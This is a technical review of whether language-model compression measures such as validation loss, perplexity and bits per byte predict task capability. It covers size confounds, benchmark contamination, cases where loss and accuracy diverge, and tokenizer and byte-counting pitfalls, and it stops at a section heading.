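Public models differ in size, design and training data, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (July 2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis trained their own models, with 14 to 600 million parameters, on samples from one text collection, Dolma-3. Some runs used each document once, some repeated the documents many times, and some added paraphrases written by another model. The researchers reported that runs of every kind and size fell on a single curve when they plotted task performance against bits per byte on held-out Dolma-3 text.

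In those runs, a model that reached a given loss by training repeatedly on the same text did about as well on tasks as one that reached it on fresh text. The researchers call validation loss, the log loss on held-out text, a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that once the loss is known, the model's size and training method don't help predict how well it will do.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from such small models. They answer mathematics and programming questions so poorly that their accuracy is almost uninformative. For those benchmarks, Qin and colleagues instead measured how many bits per byte the models needed to encode the correct answer, so this half of the evidence compares one compression score with another. The other half is more independent because it uses average accuracy on five tests of reading, common sense and elementary science.

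All the runs also drew on the same corpus. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explicitly require this for what they call the perplexity-capability correspondence, the principle that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity. The principle appeals to researchers because performance on a single task is hard to predict directly from a model's size and the amount of training data. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale.

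### Models of equal size

Size could produce much of the correlation across public models. Tan and colleagues found that the formula

$$\text{compression rate} = 3.200\,P^{-0.290} + 5.328$$

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression rate among their 80 models. Larger models also tend to do better on MMLU. If size explained the whole link, a compression score would tell an evaluator little about ability beyond what the parameter count already did.

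The paper gives no correlation between compression and MMLU with size held constant. What that correlation would be depends on how closely size tracks MMLU accuracy, as the standard formula for a partial correlation shows:

$$r_{CM \cdot S} = \frac{r_{CM} - r_{CS}\,r_{MS}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{CS}^2)(1 - r_{MS}^2)}}$$

Here *C* is compression rate, *M* is MMLU accuracy and *S* is model size, rescaled to make its relationship with *C* linear. If we treat the published figures as ordinary correlations, which is only roughly right, $r_{CM}$ is −0.884 and $r_{CS}$ is about −0.957. This value of $r_{CM}$ is compatible with either a substantial correlation between compression and MMLU accuracy among models of equal size or almost none, depending on how strongly size correlates with MMLU accuracy. If size and MMLU accuracy had a correlation of 0.80, the correlation at equal size would be about −0.68, but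 if they had a correlation of 0.92, it would be close to zero.

The older data allow a more direct check, because Huang and colleagues published every model's scores and many of the models have 6 or 7 billion parameters. The right-hand column below gives the correlations for those models alone.

| Area | All models | Models with 6–7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | −0.935 (19 models) | −0.81 (7 models) |
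| Code | −0.937 (28 models) | −0.96 (10 models) |
| Mathematics, without Qwen | −0.953 (19 models) | −0.94 (8 models) |

For code and mathematics, the correlation between compression and task scores is about as strong among models of one size as among all the models. The code result isn't due to specialist models, since the correlation is also −0.96 among the seven general-purpose models in the same-size group. The correlation for knowledge is weaker, and it weakens further to −0.67 without Mistral-7B. All these figures are imprecise because the groups are small, and the models date from 2023 and early 2024. The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that compression only measures model size.

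Models of equal size can differ in the amount and quality of their training text. A model with better training will often do better at both compression and tasks. Evaluators want a score to reflect such differences, so this shared influence isn't a problem for them.

Studies disagree on whether models with equal loss perform equally well on tasks. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, at many points during training. Perplexity strongly predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size. But *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models did better on tasks than smaller ones with the same loss. Task performance at the same loss also varied with the training algorithm and with extra training after the loss had stopped falling.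 Some of these experiments used text generated from an artificial grammar, so the results may apply less to ordinary language models.

*Scale Efficiently* (2021) reports another difference between perplexity and task performance. Pretraining perplexity improved with size almost regardless of a model's shape, meaning how its parameters were arranged, but results on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, also depended on shape. The paper recommends looking closely at models of similar size, because those are the ones developers have to choose between.

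*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) reports the least favourable result. It compared 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, and the version with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, the versions differed in their training objectives as well as their data. A model trained partly on objectives other than next-token prediction may have worse perplexity and still learn new tasks well. The experiment is a good reason not to compare such models by perplexity, but it is weaker evidence about base models that were all trained only to predict the next token.

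### Benchmarks as the yardstick

Most of these comparisons evaluate compression scores by how well they agree with benchmark results, although distrust of benchmarks is one of the main reasons for using compression scores. If models have already seen the benchmark questions, that agreement is poor evidence of ability.

In Huang and colleagues' mathematics results, Qwen-72B averaged 58.1, while Jamba-52B, which compressed mathematics papers almost equally well, averaged 42.7. A contamination check suggested that the Qwen models had trained on questions from two of the four benchmarks, possibly including test questions from one of them. The researchers therefore left all three Qwen models out of the fit. Including them weakens the correlation from −0.953 to −0.89.

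The check, called Min-K% Prob, averages the log loss on the 20% of tokens in each question that the model found hardest to predict. If that average is low, the model has probably seen the question before. But a model that is simply better at predicting text also tends to have a lower average. The check therefore relies on the same kind of measurement, log loss, that the benchmark is supposed to validate. Huang and colleagues limited this problem by acting only on extreme cases.

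The DeepSeek-Coder models also did better on two programming tests than their compression scores predicted. The researchers suspected that these models had trained on private data resembling the tests, but could not confirm it and kept them in the analysis. Such a result could mean that a model's training data was contaminated or that the model has an ability the compression score missed. Which explanation seems more likely depends on whether one trusts the compression score or the benchmark, and the correlation between them can't show which is correct.

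Contamination can also make the correlation look weaker or stronger than it should. If a few developers train on the test questions, as Qwen's developers may have done, their models' inflated scores add scatter and weaken the correlation. But if the questions are widely available online and larger models memorise more of them, contamination strengthens the correlation by raising benchmark scores most for the models that already compress best.

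MMLU is especially exposed to contamination because its questions had been public for years before many of the models in Tan and colleagues' comparison appeared. Asking for a letter from A to D also rewards practice with multiple-choice tests. Huang and colleagues tried to avoid this by showing models the question without the options and comparing the probabilities of the written-out answers. The correlation between compressed size and MMLU score was −0.890 for web pages and −0.930 for textbooks, which resemble the exam more closely. The multiple-choice format alone is therefore unlikely to explain the link, but memorised questions still could. A cleaner test would measure compression on newly published text and performance on newly written tasks.

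### What the correlation says about optimisation

Even a correlation free of these problems would describe only the models that exist. Suppose a model saves bits on the test text in two ways:

$$\text{bits saved} = g + h$$

The first part, *g*, comes from knowledge and skills that also help with tasks. The second, *h*, comes from peculiarities of the test text that are useless elsewhere, such as the standard layout of a particular website. If the two vary independently across models and *g* accounts for 90% of the variation in bits saved, the correlation between bits saved and *g* is $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95, which is as strong as the correlations in the published comparisons.

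The developers of those models had little reason to pursue *h*. A developer competing on the compression score would have a reason to, and would improve whichever part of the score was easier to increase. If that were *h*, the score would keep improving while ability stayed the same. The correlation of 0.95 doesn't show whether this would happen, because it depends on how much *h* has varied so far, not on how easily someone could increase it.

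A few experiments have used the link between loss and benchmark scores instead of only observing it. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) used the losses of 90 public models on text from 9,841 web domains to look for domains where low loss went with high benchmark scores. The researchers then trained new models on pages of that kind. Benchmark results improved for models with 160 million parameters, and most of the follow-up experiments, on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, pointed to larger gains. The correlations were therefore useful for building better models, but the researchers used them to choose training data that would raise benchmark scores, which is different from rewarding a model for low loss.

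Loss can also be a good guide to ordinary training decisions. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters trained with different batch sizes (the amount of text a model processes before each update of its weights). The batch size with the lowest validation loss was generally also close to the best for task performance. Loss was easier to use than accuracy on single tasks because that accuracy varied so much.

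The link was much weaker in *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026), where researchers added different kinds of material to models' post-training data. The correlation between the improvement in perplexity and the gain in accuracy was 0.38 when they added context. It was 0.30 when they added dictionary material, too weak to distinguish confidently from zero. Some models improved in perplexity without doing better on tasks, and others did better on tasks without improving in perplexity. Correlations are usually weaker when the differences between models are small, but a developer choosing between two versions of the same model has to compare small differences.

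## When do compression and capability come apart?

A model can compress new text better than another and still do worse on tasks, even without contamination or gaming. The two models may have learned from different data, or one may adapt better to later training. A task may also depend on a few tokens that barely affect the average loss. Because log loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its choices, the model that picks the right answer more often can have the higher loss.

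### Different training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared loss on general text with loss on task questions across more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). For the tasks, they measured log loss on the correct answer rather than accuracy. Their own models had about 420 million parameters and used either Llama, a transformer design like that of most language models, or Mamba, a very different design that isn't a transformer. They trained these models on FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web pages) or an uncopyrighted version of The Pile (a mixed collection), and included public models for comparison.

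Both losses fall as a model trains, and together they trace a curve:

$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

The two *E* terms are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data could reach. The researchers fitted *K* and κ to the checkpoints, then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether models stayed on the same curve. Model size, context length and learning rate made almost no difference, and the tokenizer and architecture made little difference. Changing the training data moved models to a clearly different curve. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

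The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training. Text loss is an average over five collections, and task loss over five benchmarks.

| Model | Training data | Loss on general text | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
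| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The first two Llama models predicted general text equally well, but their losses on the answers differed by 0.74. The model trained on The Pile predicted text best and still did much worse on the answers than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu.

Most of that 0.74 comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice academic exam on which the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33. Without MMLU, the gap between their averages shrinks to about 0.16, and the C4 model was slightly ahead on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense. Educational web pages presumably resemble exam questions more than general web pages do, so the C4 model was mainly less prepared for exams rather than worse at everything.

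The ranking of models can also depend on the test text, because models best predict the kind of text they trained on. On held-out C4 text, the Mamba model trained on C4 had a loss of 3.17 and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 3.66. On FineWeb-Edu text, the C4 model had the higher loss, at 3.31 compared with 2.90.

Lourie and colleagues base what they call the perplexity-capability correspondence on these experiments. They rely on it in studies that keep the data fixed and vary the model, and they note that research on training data probably needs other methods. Competing developers rarely train on the same data, so comparisons between their models rarely meet this condition. The strong correlations across public models suggest that the curves usually lie close enough together for large differences in loss to be informative about capability, but a small difference between two developers'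 models is much weaker evidence.

The correspondence may also have exceptions when the data is the same. Some public models in the comparison did not fit the expected curve. These models used the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them, unlike Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own models, but the researchers did not test whether this caused the mismatch.

### Lower loss, worse results after further training

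The base model with the lowest loss does not always perform best after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1. The researchers compared versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained with different weight decay settings on 140 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned each version on six sets of reasoning problems.

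Validation loss was 2.6088 with weight decay at 0.1, 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. Before fine-tuning, accuracy on five standard benchmarks followed the same order, at 61%, 60% and 56%. After fine-tuning, both versions with higher weight decay did noticeably better on the reasoning problems than the version with the lowest loss, and the 0.3 version did best. Validation loss ranked the base models correctly but did not predict which one would learn most from further training.

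This result is compatible with the correspondence between perplexity and capability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning them and varied weight decay only between 0.033 and 0.1.

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with five groups of models, the largest having 4 billion parameters. In four groups, the weight decay that gave the best reasoning results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest loss, and in the fifth the two were the same. Lower loss still tended to go with better results overall. The researchers think that in very large models trained for a long time, the benefit of a markedly lower loss may outweigh the benefit of adapting better to fine-tuning. Models with higher weight decay overfitted their training data less, and simple classifiers could more easily identify the topic or sentiment of a text from their internal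 activity. Either difference might explain why they adapted better, but the evidence for both is only correlational.

Loss can also fail to track task results when models are trained with methods that save memory. One such approach, low-rank pretraining, restricts a model's weights, or the updates to them, to a form with fewer independent numbers. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared five low-rank methods with ordinary full-rank training, all on C4, and tested the models on 11 tasks without fine-tuning. The table gives the results for models with 350 million parameters. The third column is the simple average of the 11 published scores. ReCoRD tests reading comprehension and BLiMP tests grammar.

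| Method | Perplexity | Average of 11 tasks | ReCoRD | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fira | 17.40 | 42.8 | 47.0 | 76.2 |
| Full-rank | 19.43 | 42.0 | 45.4 | 79.5 |
| CoLA | 19.58 | 43.4 | 55.5 | 78.2 |
| GaLore | 19.87 | 41.7 | 41.2 | 77.1 |
| SLTrain | 20.64 | 42.8 | 52.2 | 78.7 |
| ReLoRA | 29.99 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 76.6 |

Fira had the best perplexity and the worst grammar score. SLTrain matched Fira's average score despite a perplexity more than three points higher, and CoLA had a higher average than both. But CoLA's lead depends on ReCoRD. Without that task, Fira comes first with 42.4 and CoLA second with 42.2. Shivagunde and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

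ReLoRA had by far the worst perplexity and also the lowest average task score. Across 90 checkpoints of different sizes and methods, predictions based on validation loss alone had a correlation of about 0.87 with average task scores. Adding eight measurements of the models' weights, activations and training paths raised the correlation to 0.91. Loss was therefore useful for predicting scores across the whole range, but not for choosing among methods a few perplexity points apart.

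### Rare tokens that decide the answer

A compression score weights an ability by how many bits it saves on the test text, which may have little to do with how useful the ability is. Suppose that one token in 1,000 decides whether an answer is right, and that a model gives the correct token a probability of about 5%, for a loss of 3 nats. Learning to predict that token perfectly would lower the average loss by only 0.003 nats. Another model could instead lower its loss by 0.01 nats on each of the other 999 tokens, mostly by predicting common phrases slightly better. Its average loss would fall more than three times as much, but it would still get the answer wrong.

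Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch of this kind in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, which tested shrunken versions of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions were made with GPTQ and AWQ, which are methods of quantisation, or storing each weight with fewer bits. The GPTQ version had better perplexity on Wikipedia text (7.49 against 7.62) and scored slightly higher on classifying financial text (64.7 against 64.1). But on financial questions that mostly required calculation, it scored 57.2, while the AWQ version scored 61.0 and the original model 62.7.

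Perplexity ranked the six shrinking methods tested in the same order as their drops in classification performance, but not in the same order as their drops on numerical questions. Encyclopedia articles contain few multi-step calculations, so getting worse at them probably has little effect on a model's average loss on this text. Severe damage was easy to see. For example, the Wanda method, which removed half the weights, raised perplexity to 18.17 and cut the numerical score to 21.9.

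### Long documents

Averaging is a particular problem when a task depends on something much earlier in a long document. Perplexity on short texts predicts results on short tasks well, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that the link is substantially weaker for long ones. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, had a perplexity on long text comparable to that of models built for long contexts. It did well because nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one.

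Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, tested this explanation with LongEval, a benchmark in which a model reads a long list of labelled lines and reports the number on one of them. Most of the reply is a stock sentence that the model could write without the list. Perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the reply was almost unrelated to it.

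Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked. To find them, the researchers ran a strong model twice, once with all the preceding text $l_i$ and once with only a short stretch $s_i$, such as the last 64 tokens. The gain from the longer context is

$$\text{gain}(x_i) = \log P(x_i \mid l_i) - \log P(x_i \mid s_i)$$

In a collection of government reports, the earlier text made fewer than 10% of tokens more than seven times as probable (a gain above 2 nats). LongPPL, Fang and colleagues' alternative score, is the perplexity on tokens with a large gain, excluding those to which the strong model still gave a very low probability. On those reports, LongPPL correlated at −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, while ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with them.

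The experiments support the diagnosis, but LongPPL no longer guarantees that accurate probabilities get the best expected score. It counts a token only if the earlier text made that token much more likely. Suppose that at some point in a novel the next word is equally likely to be a character's name from chapter one or an ordinary word. LongPPL would count the cases where the name appears and ignore the others. A model that always gave the name a probability of 1 would then get a perfect score, although it would be wrong half the time. LongPPL may work well on existing models and still be easy for a developer to game.

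LongPPL is a specialised measure. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity, on short chains of reasoning by Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

Methods for extending a model's context can keep perplexity low without enabling the model to use the extra text. One of them, position interpolation, shrinks the distances between tokens in the model's representation. If a developer extends the context fourfold, the model treats tokens 8,000 places apart as if they were 2,000 apart, a distance that occurred in training. It also distinguishes nearby positions less sharply. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) argue in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* that this works for natural language because its patterns look similar at different scales, but can fail on tasks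 where the relevant distances do not grow with the text. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which models kept a low perplexity even when they could not access the relevant information. They suggest that this explains why YaRN, another popular method for extending context, is effective.

### A theorem about copying

Veličković and colleagues also prove that an average can hide a definite mistake. They consider a transformer that has to copy a string of zeros and ones, always outputs the bit it considers most probable, and represents positions in one of the usual ways. Suppose there is some endless string of which the model can copy any opening stretch, always giving the correct next bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for every sufficiently large length *N* there is another string that the model copies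 wrongly, although its average loss on that string is less than

$$-\log(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

where ε can be as small as one likes, provided *N* is large enough. If the model is almost certain of each bit of the first string, its average loss on the second is close to zero.

The proof makes the second string by flipping one bit of the first. According to an earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues, changing a small enough fraction of such a model's input barely changes its predictions, as long as the last symbol stays the same. One bit is a tiny fraction of a long string, so the model still outputs the original string, getting the flipped bit wrong.

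The loss on that bit is high but bounded, because the proof assumes that the software keeps every probability above some minimum. If the loss is 10 nats on that bit and 0.001 on every other bit, the average loss is 0.101 nats for a string of 100 bits and 0.0011 for a string of 100,000. The total code length still includes the 10 nats, but dividing by *N* shrinks their contribution to the average. Veličković and colleagues also show that if the loss on the first string approaches zero as the string gets longer, the training signal from the second string vanishes too, so training hardly corrects the mistake.

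The researchers tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B by asking it to copy a string of 0s or a string of 0s ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the model's predictions for the two became more alike, and so did its average losses. It still gave the 0s a high probability at most lengths, but the probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed. The measurements were noisy, partly because the model sometimes lost count and tried to end its reply early. A small transformer trained only to copy bits showed the same trends.

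The theorem concerns a single model and a string constructed to make that model fail, whereas a compression score compares models on text that nobody chose for this purpose. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model with a lower average loss on ordinary text is likely to be less capable. It also does not estimate how often strings that make a model fail occur in books, articles or code. If they were common in a test text, each failure would add its full loss to the total, and a model that avoided these failures would score better.

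### Accuracy and confidence

Veličković and colleagues also argue that log loss can favour the less accurate of two models even when there is only one token to predict and nothing to average away. Consider questions with two possible answers, and a model that gives its chosen answer the same probability *c* every time. If it is right in a fraction *a* of cases, its average loss is

$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

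A model that is 80% accurate and 80% confident has an average loss of 0.50 nats. One that is 85% accurate and 99% confident has a higher average loss, 0.70 nats, although it answers more questions correctly. Nearly all of that loss comes from the 15% of answers it gets wrong, each of which has a loss of 4.6 nats. At 99% confidence, it would have to be right about 89% of the time to match the first model's loss.

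An underconfident model can also have a higher loss than a less accurate one. A model with 90% accuracy and 60% confidence has a loss of 0.55 nats, while one with 85% accuracy and 90% confidence has a loss of 0.43 nats.

Log loss is working as intended in these examples, since it scores probabilities rather than choices. If the 85% accurate model had also been 85% confident, its loss would have been 0.42, lower than that of the 80% accurate model. Someone who relies on a model's probabilities, for instance to decide when to check an answer, has good reason to prefer the well-calibrated model. But a ranking by log loss can be wrong for someone who uses only the top answer, who should prefer the more accurate model.

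How often compression and capability diverge depends partly on how closely the test resembles the training data. Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss were usually more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate checkpoint on these longer strings had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident.

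## Can the tokenizer or the scoring protocol distort the result?

The tokenizer or the scoring protocol can distort the result enough to reverse the order of two models. Perplexity per token cannot be compared across tokenizers. Bits per byte removes most of that problem, leaving errors that are usually below 1%. The scoring protocol can distort scores more, especially by changing how much preceding text a model has when it predicts each token. In one comparison, the same model scored 0.600 or 0.843 bits per byte on a collection of code, depending on how the evaluators split the files.

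### Tokens of different sizes

A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can use longer tokens, so it splits a text into fewer of them. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict. *Byte Language Models* (2026) states formally that any reversible way of splitting a text preserves its total entropy, so smaller tokens only spread the same information over more predictions.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, give typical token sizes from OpenAI's 2026 contest for very small language models. On the contest's web text, a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens averaged about 2.4 bytes per token, and one of 8,192 averaged about 3.7. Suppose that two models, one with each tokenizer, both compress the text to 1.12 bits per byte. Their perplexities follow from

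$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\,\text{BPB} \,\times\, \text{bytes per token}}$$

which gives $2^{1.12 \times 2.4} \approx 6.4$ for the first and $2^{1.12 \times 3.7} \approx 17.7$ for the second. The second model looks almost three times as uncertain, although both would produce files of the same size.

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens corrects this. The first model uses 2.69 bits per token and its tokens average 2.4 bytes, while the second uses 4.14 bits per token and its tokens average 3.7 bytes, so both score 1.12 bits per byte.

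The repair also changes the ranking of real models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) scored five models on 2023 versions of English Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Vocabulary | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32,000 | 2.31 | 0.603 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 2.39 | 0.611 |
| Qwen-7B | 152,000 | 2.75 | 0.622 |
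| Baichuan2-7B | 126,000 | 2.71 | 0.635 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 65,000 | 2.70 | 0.665 |

The last three models rank in the opposite order when scored per token. Models with larger vocabularies generally needed more bits per token but had fewer tokens to predict. Qwen's tokenizer split the articles into 12.4 million tokens, and Llama-2's split them into 14.3 million.

### What bits per byte does not remove

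In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer by scoring untrained models that give every token the same probability. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, such a model needs $\log_2 V$ bits for each, so

$$\text{BPB} = \text{tokens per byte} \times \log_2 V$$

With the two Parameter Golf tokenizers, this comes to 10/2.4 = 4.17 and 13/3.7 = 3.51. Neither model has learned anything, but the one with the larger vocabulary scores better. Its tokenizer contains more of the strings that are common in ordinary text, so even random guessing among tokens is more likely to produce such text. A larger vocabulary helps only up to a point. On English web pages, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that an untrained model scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

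They also prove that a score cannot make untrained models tie if it has two other properties. The first is that it gives the best expected result only to the true probabilities, and the second is that it gives equal results to any two systems that assign the same probability to every text. If two tokenizers' untrained models assign different probabilities, and the test text is generated from the first model, then the first model's probabilities are the true ones. Another model with the first tokenizer could copy the second untrained model's predictions. By the first property, this copy must score worse than the first untrained model. By the second property, it must score the same as the second untrained model, so the two untrained models cannot tie.

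Bits per byte scores the model and tokenizer together, which is appropriate for measuring compression. If the pair needs fewer bits, it compresses the text better, whichever part is responsible. The score misleads only if someone attributes all of it to what the model learned, or assumes that a gain from a new tokenizer is a gain in ability.

Schaeffer and Koyejo checked that last assumption on a network that other researchers had trained 85 times on the same documents, each time with a different tokenizer. The correlation between bits per byte on a benchmark's text and the benchmark score was +0.02 for grammar, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests, and −0.30 for mathematics. Noise partly explains why these correlations are weak, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs. But the grammar test had the weakest correlation even though it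 was the least noisy.

Their results for 49 other models suggest a further reason. The code length of a correct multiple-choice answer includes the bits needed to specify that the answer is one of those listed, as well as the bits needed to pick the right one. Most of the difference between tokenizers was in the first part, which does not affect accuracy.

Which tokenizer scores best can depend on the formula, so replacing bits per byte with another formula does not settle which is best. The unigram-normalised loss compares a model with a simple one that predicts each token only from how common it is. In Schaeffer and Koyejo's reanalysis of 56 published results, the vocabulary that scored best on this loss had between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens, depending on model size, whereas the largest vocabulary tried, 96,256 tokens, always scored best on bits per character.

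### One text, many tokenisations

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary containing "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab". The string "cab" could then be a single token, "ca" and "b", "c" and "ab", or three separate letters. A model gives some probability to each version, and the probability of the string *s* is the sum over every token sequence *T* that spells it:

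$$P(s) = \sum_{T \to s} P(T)$$

Several token sequences can spell the same string, but evaluators usually count only the one that the tokenizer produces by default. Leaving out the others makes the string's probability too small and its code length too long. If the default sequence has 99% of the string's total probability, the code length is too long by $-\log_2 0.99$, or about 0.0145 bits.

The score is still valid despite this error. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that probabilities computed in the usual way can add up to less than 1 over all strings. A decoder could still recover the text from a code based on these probabilities, but the code wastes some of its capacity on token sequences that never occur.

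The number of possible tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of a text, so researchers estimate the sum of their probabilities from a sample. Cao and Rimell (2021) argued in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* that the full sum better reflects what a model can do, because the default tokenisation may split an unfamiliar word badly. They trained models on English and German news. Summing over tokenisations made almost no difference on similar news, but it lowered perplexity by up to 1.9% on abstracts of English scientific papers and by up to 0.9% on German web pages. Perplexity on the abstracts was about 179 per word, or 7.5 bits, so a 1.9% reduction saves only about 0.03 bits per word.

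Chirkova and colleagues measured the gap directly in code length for GPT-2 and for BLOOM, a multilingual model. It was below 0.5% in most cases, but 1% to 2% on some text that contained long, complex words or differed from the training data. On transcripts of White House speeches, the gap was 1.99% for GPT-2 and 0.23% for BLOOM. An error that differs this much between models could reverse a close result, though both models were small and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

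Evidence from newer models also points to a small effect. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) reports that most of the probability lies on the default tokenisation, the only one models see in training. Vieira and colleagues tried a related correction that moves probability from impossible token sequences to possible ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, it saved about 1.4 bits per string, or almost 1% of the code length of an average newspaper sentence from the Penn Treebank. The saving is the same for a string of any length, so it would hardly matter for a long article.

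Researchers can also avoid the default tokenisation by converting a model to predict one byte at a time. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that an equivalent byte-level model exists. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a faster conversion, which at each step adds up the probabilities of all valid token sequences that match the text so far. This conversion barely changed the scores. OLMo2-1B went from 0.85 to 0.87 bits per character on English, and Qwen3-1.7B went from 3.50 to 3.43 on Chinese.

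Cutting the text at an arbitrary character and predicting the next one gave a far worse score, 6.94 bits per character for the same English model. OLMo2-1B gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello", but gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005 after "Hello wor", because " world" was always a single token in its training data. An evaluator who splits a text mid-word and tokenises the pieces separately could introduce the same error at every cut.

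### Counting the bytes

UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Russian letter and three for most Chinese characters. Qwen3's 3.43 bits per Chinese character is therefore about 1.14 bits per byte. OLMo2's figure for English is 0.87 per character or per byte, so Chinese looks four times as hard to predict per character but only 1.3 times as hard per byte. Neither ratio measures how well the models know the two languages.

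This effect cancels when two models score the same text, but not when someone compares scores across languages. In Tan and colleagues' results, Gemma-4-31B compressed non-English encyclopedia articles to 6.09% of their size and English ones to 6.98%. Scripts that use several bytes per character contain many easily predicted bytes, so the lower figure probably does not mean that the model knows the other languages better than English. *Quantifying LLM Base Model Quality through Compression* (2025), which introduces a leaderboard for Danish, English and Python text, accordingly warns readers to compare models only within the same dataset.

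The same visible text can also have different byte counts. Unicode can represent "é" as one character of two bytes, or as a plain "e" followed by an accent, which takes three bytes, so "café" takes five or six bytes. If a model uses 12 bits to encode it, the score is 2.4 or 2.0 bits per byte. Tan and colleagues convert all their text to the shorter form, called NFC, before scoring. Some tokenizers normalise text themselves. Dividing by the size of the original text would then credit the model for bytes it never had to predict, and the decoder could not restore the original file.

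A tokenizer that cannot represent every byte can also distort the score. *TokEval* (2026), Clara Meister's set of tests for tokenizers, includes three tokenizers whose vocabularies lacked some of the 256 possible byte values. The missing values shifted the affected models' bits per byte on code.

In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) list the mistakes they found in their own scoring programs. One program did not divide by bytes, so it reported 3.20 bits per token as bits per byte, an error large enough to notice. Another counted the bytes of a re-encoded copy of the text, which was slightly shorter than the text the model had predicted, so it reported 0.9792 bits per byte instead of 0.9774, a difference too small to notice by looking. Parameter Golf also had disputes over byte counts and invalid byte-level mixtures.

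Such errors can also distort scores on task benchmarks. In the same project, a mishandled space lowered one model's accuracy from 24.0% to 9.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

### How much context the model has

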